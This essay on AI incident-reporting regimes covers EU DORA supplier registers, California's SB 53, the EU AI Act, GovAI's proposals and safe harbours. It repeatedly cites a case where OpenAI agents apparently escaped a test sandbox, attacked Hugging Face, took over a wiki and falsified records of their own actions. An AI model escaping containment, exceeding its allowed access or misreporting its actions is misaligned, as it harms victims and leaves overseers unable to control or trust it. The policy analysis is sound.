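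The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, comes closest to producing a dependency table for a whole industry. Banks, insurers and other financial firms must keep a register of their technology suppliers, including subcontractors that support important functions. Before signing a contract for such a function, a firm must consider how easily it could replace the supplier and how much it already depends on that supplier. Supervisors combine the registers to find the suppliers that many firms rely on, and designate the most important ones for direct oversight. Supervisors can inspect these suppliers, recommend changes, and fine them for refusing to cooperate with an investigation.

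The first list of designated suppliers, published on 18 November 2025, had 19 names. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company that mainly develops AI models. Cloudflare was also missing, and on the same day an oversized file in its systems disrupted ChatGPT and Claude. Cloudflare may not have met the criteria, which concern financial firms, but the coincidence shows how hard it is to predict which supplier will cause the next shared outage.

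A register of suppliers can still miss shared components. Suppose two vendors each sell a bank a fraud detector built on the same open-weight model. The bank would list both vendors but might not list the model's developer, since neither vendor buys a continuing service from it. An AI regulator that adopted such a register would need to add entries for base models, datasets and testing contractors.

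### Testing the rules on the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face is a good test of the AI laws. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the state's law, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons why the law didn't cover the escape. The law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running.

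The second reason is open to question. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It excludes evaluations designed to elicit that deception. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking. Sixteen days after the hearing, METR published its finding that some agents had falsified records of their own actions. The exclusion therefore may not apply, although the state could still reasonably decide that the risk of catastrophe had not risen enough.

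A duty to report the attack would have made little difference to the timing of disclosure. OpenAI told the public the day after it connected its agents to the attack, well within California's 15-day deadline. Reports about the agents' earlier misconduct in May and June would have been more useful, but those events were even further below the reporting threshold.

OpenAI notified EU authorities about the attack, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance think tank GovAI. It isn't clear that OpenAI had to, because the AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, major disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property, and a break-in at a software company is hard to fit into that list.

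The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that developers use only for research before putting them on the market. Nearly all the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model, so the legal duty might depend on the few that were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Code of Practice fits the case better because it gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model.

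*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), an article on a training company's website, says the European Commission confirmed in September that it had received a serious incident report about a German wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over. The Commission didn't say when the report arrived or which provision it came under.

Hennis suggests that OpenAI reported the event partly because it had just said publicly that it needed to disclose more. The Code also makes it less risky to report a doubtful case, because its signatories agree that a report is "not an admission of wrongdoing". The Commission could fine a provider that stays silent up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

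### What GovAI proposes

GovAI's brief uses the Hugging Face attack to argue that current rules do not reliably lead to reports, independent investigations or lessons for other companies. Even after OpenAI notified the EU, EU rules did not require an outside investigation or routine sharing of what OpenAI had learned.

GovAI proposes extending mandatory reporting to near misses, and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Together, these changes would probably have covered the agents' failed attempt to get online on 8 May and their later successes. But OpenAI would have reported these events only if the staff who saw them had understood them, and they mostly had not. The January break-in through Irregular's environments would also have been missed, because Anthropic didn't discover it until August.

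GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. METR and Redwood could examine only what OpenAI had agreed to, which excluded the earlier incidents in training. An investigator with legal powers could have examined those incidents for the root cause.

Two further proposals would make investigations easier. One would make it possible to identify whose agent was responsible, which Hugging Face couldn't do from its own records. The other would specify what data developers must preserve. If that data included the base model, suppliers and test environment for each run, investigators could search for other systems with the same fault. Kara's recommendations don't mention shared suppliers specifically.

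The last recommendation is probably the most important for shared failures. Developers would have to plan how to fix what went wrong, and someone would check that they had done it. The lessons would also go to the whole industry, whereas the findings from the Davis-Besse nuclear plant never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

These proposals depend on agreement about what counts as an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents too, but notes that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025. If two developers classify the same supplier's fault differently, a regulator may never connect the two reports.

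### Candour

One objection to wider reporting is that companies will write less honest reports. Hoefer points out that a candid report may describe exactly what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew at the time. Other developers need these details to avoid the same failure, but a plaintiff or prosecutor can also use them to build a case. Matias and Zhang think New York's law gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting altogether.

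The usual remedy is a safe harbour, which protects those who report from some of the legal consequences. GovAI recommends piloting this. IAPS's 2024 proposal, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, combines a safe harbour with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the Super Intelligence Force has since urged federal agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. Limiting regulatory liability would not by itself prevent a victim such as Hugging Face from suing.

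American aviation has had a safe harbour since the 1970s for pilots who report their mistakes. Pilots can send confidential reports to NASA, which removes identifying details and has no power to punish anyone. A pilot who broke a rule by mistake and reported it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

This approach is harder to apply to AI companies because there are only a few leading developers, so a report may be easy to recognise even without the company's name. Removing identifying details could also remove the supplier's name, which other customers need to find out whether they have the same fault. It would be better to keep the supplier's name and restrict how regulators and courts can use the report, while leaving them free to gather the same facts in other ways.

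### Too many reports

A second objection is that a broad reporting duty can make the serious cases hard to find. By September 2026, AI companies and outside researchers were already investigating tens of thousands of incidents. If a regulator received 20,000 reports, spending an hour on each would take about 12 person-years. Even if analysts could screen out 85% early, as they do with the far smaller number of nuclear reports, 3,000 would be left for closer study.

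*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws on nine safety-critical industries and discusses both mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. One compromise is to require full reports of serious incidents and something lighter for near misses. The EU's Code already treats the two differently. Hennis notes that developers must consider near misses when they review their own risks, but must report only serious incidents.

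This arrangement keeps the regulator's workload down, but it can hide a shared cause. Suppose three developers each find an open internet connection in the same contractor's test environment and close it before any harm occurs. Each records a near miss internally but doesn't report it, so the contractor's fourth customer is not told about the fault. A short notice naming the contractor, the environment and the fault would be enough to warn that customer. A regulator could also sort thousands of such notices by supplier without reading them all.
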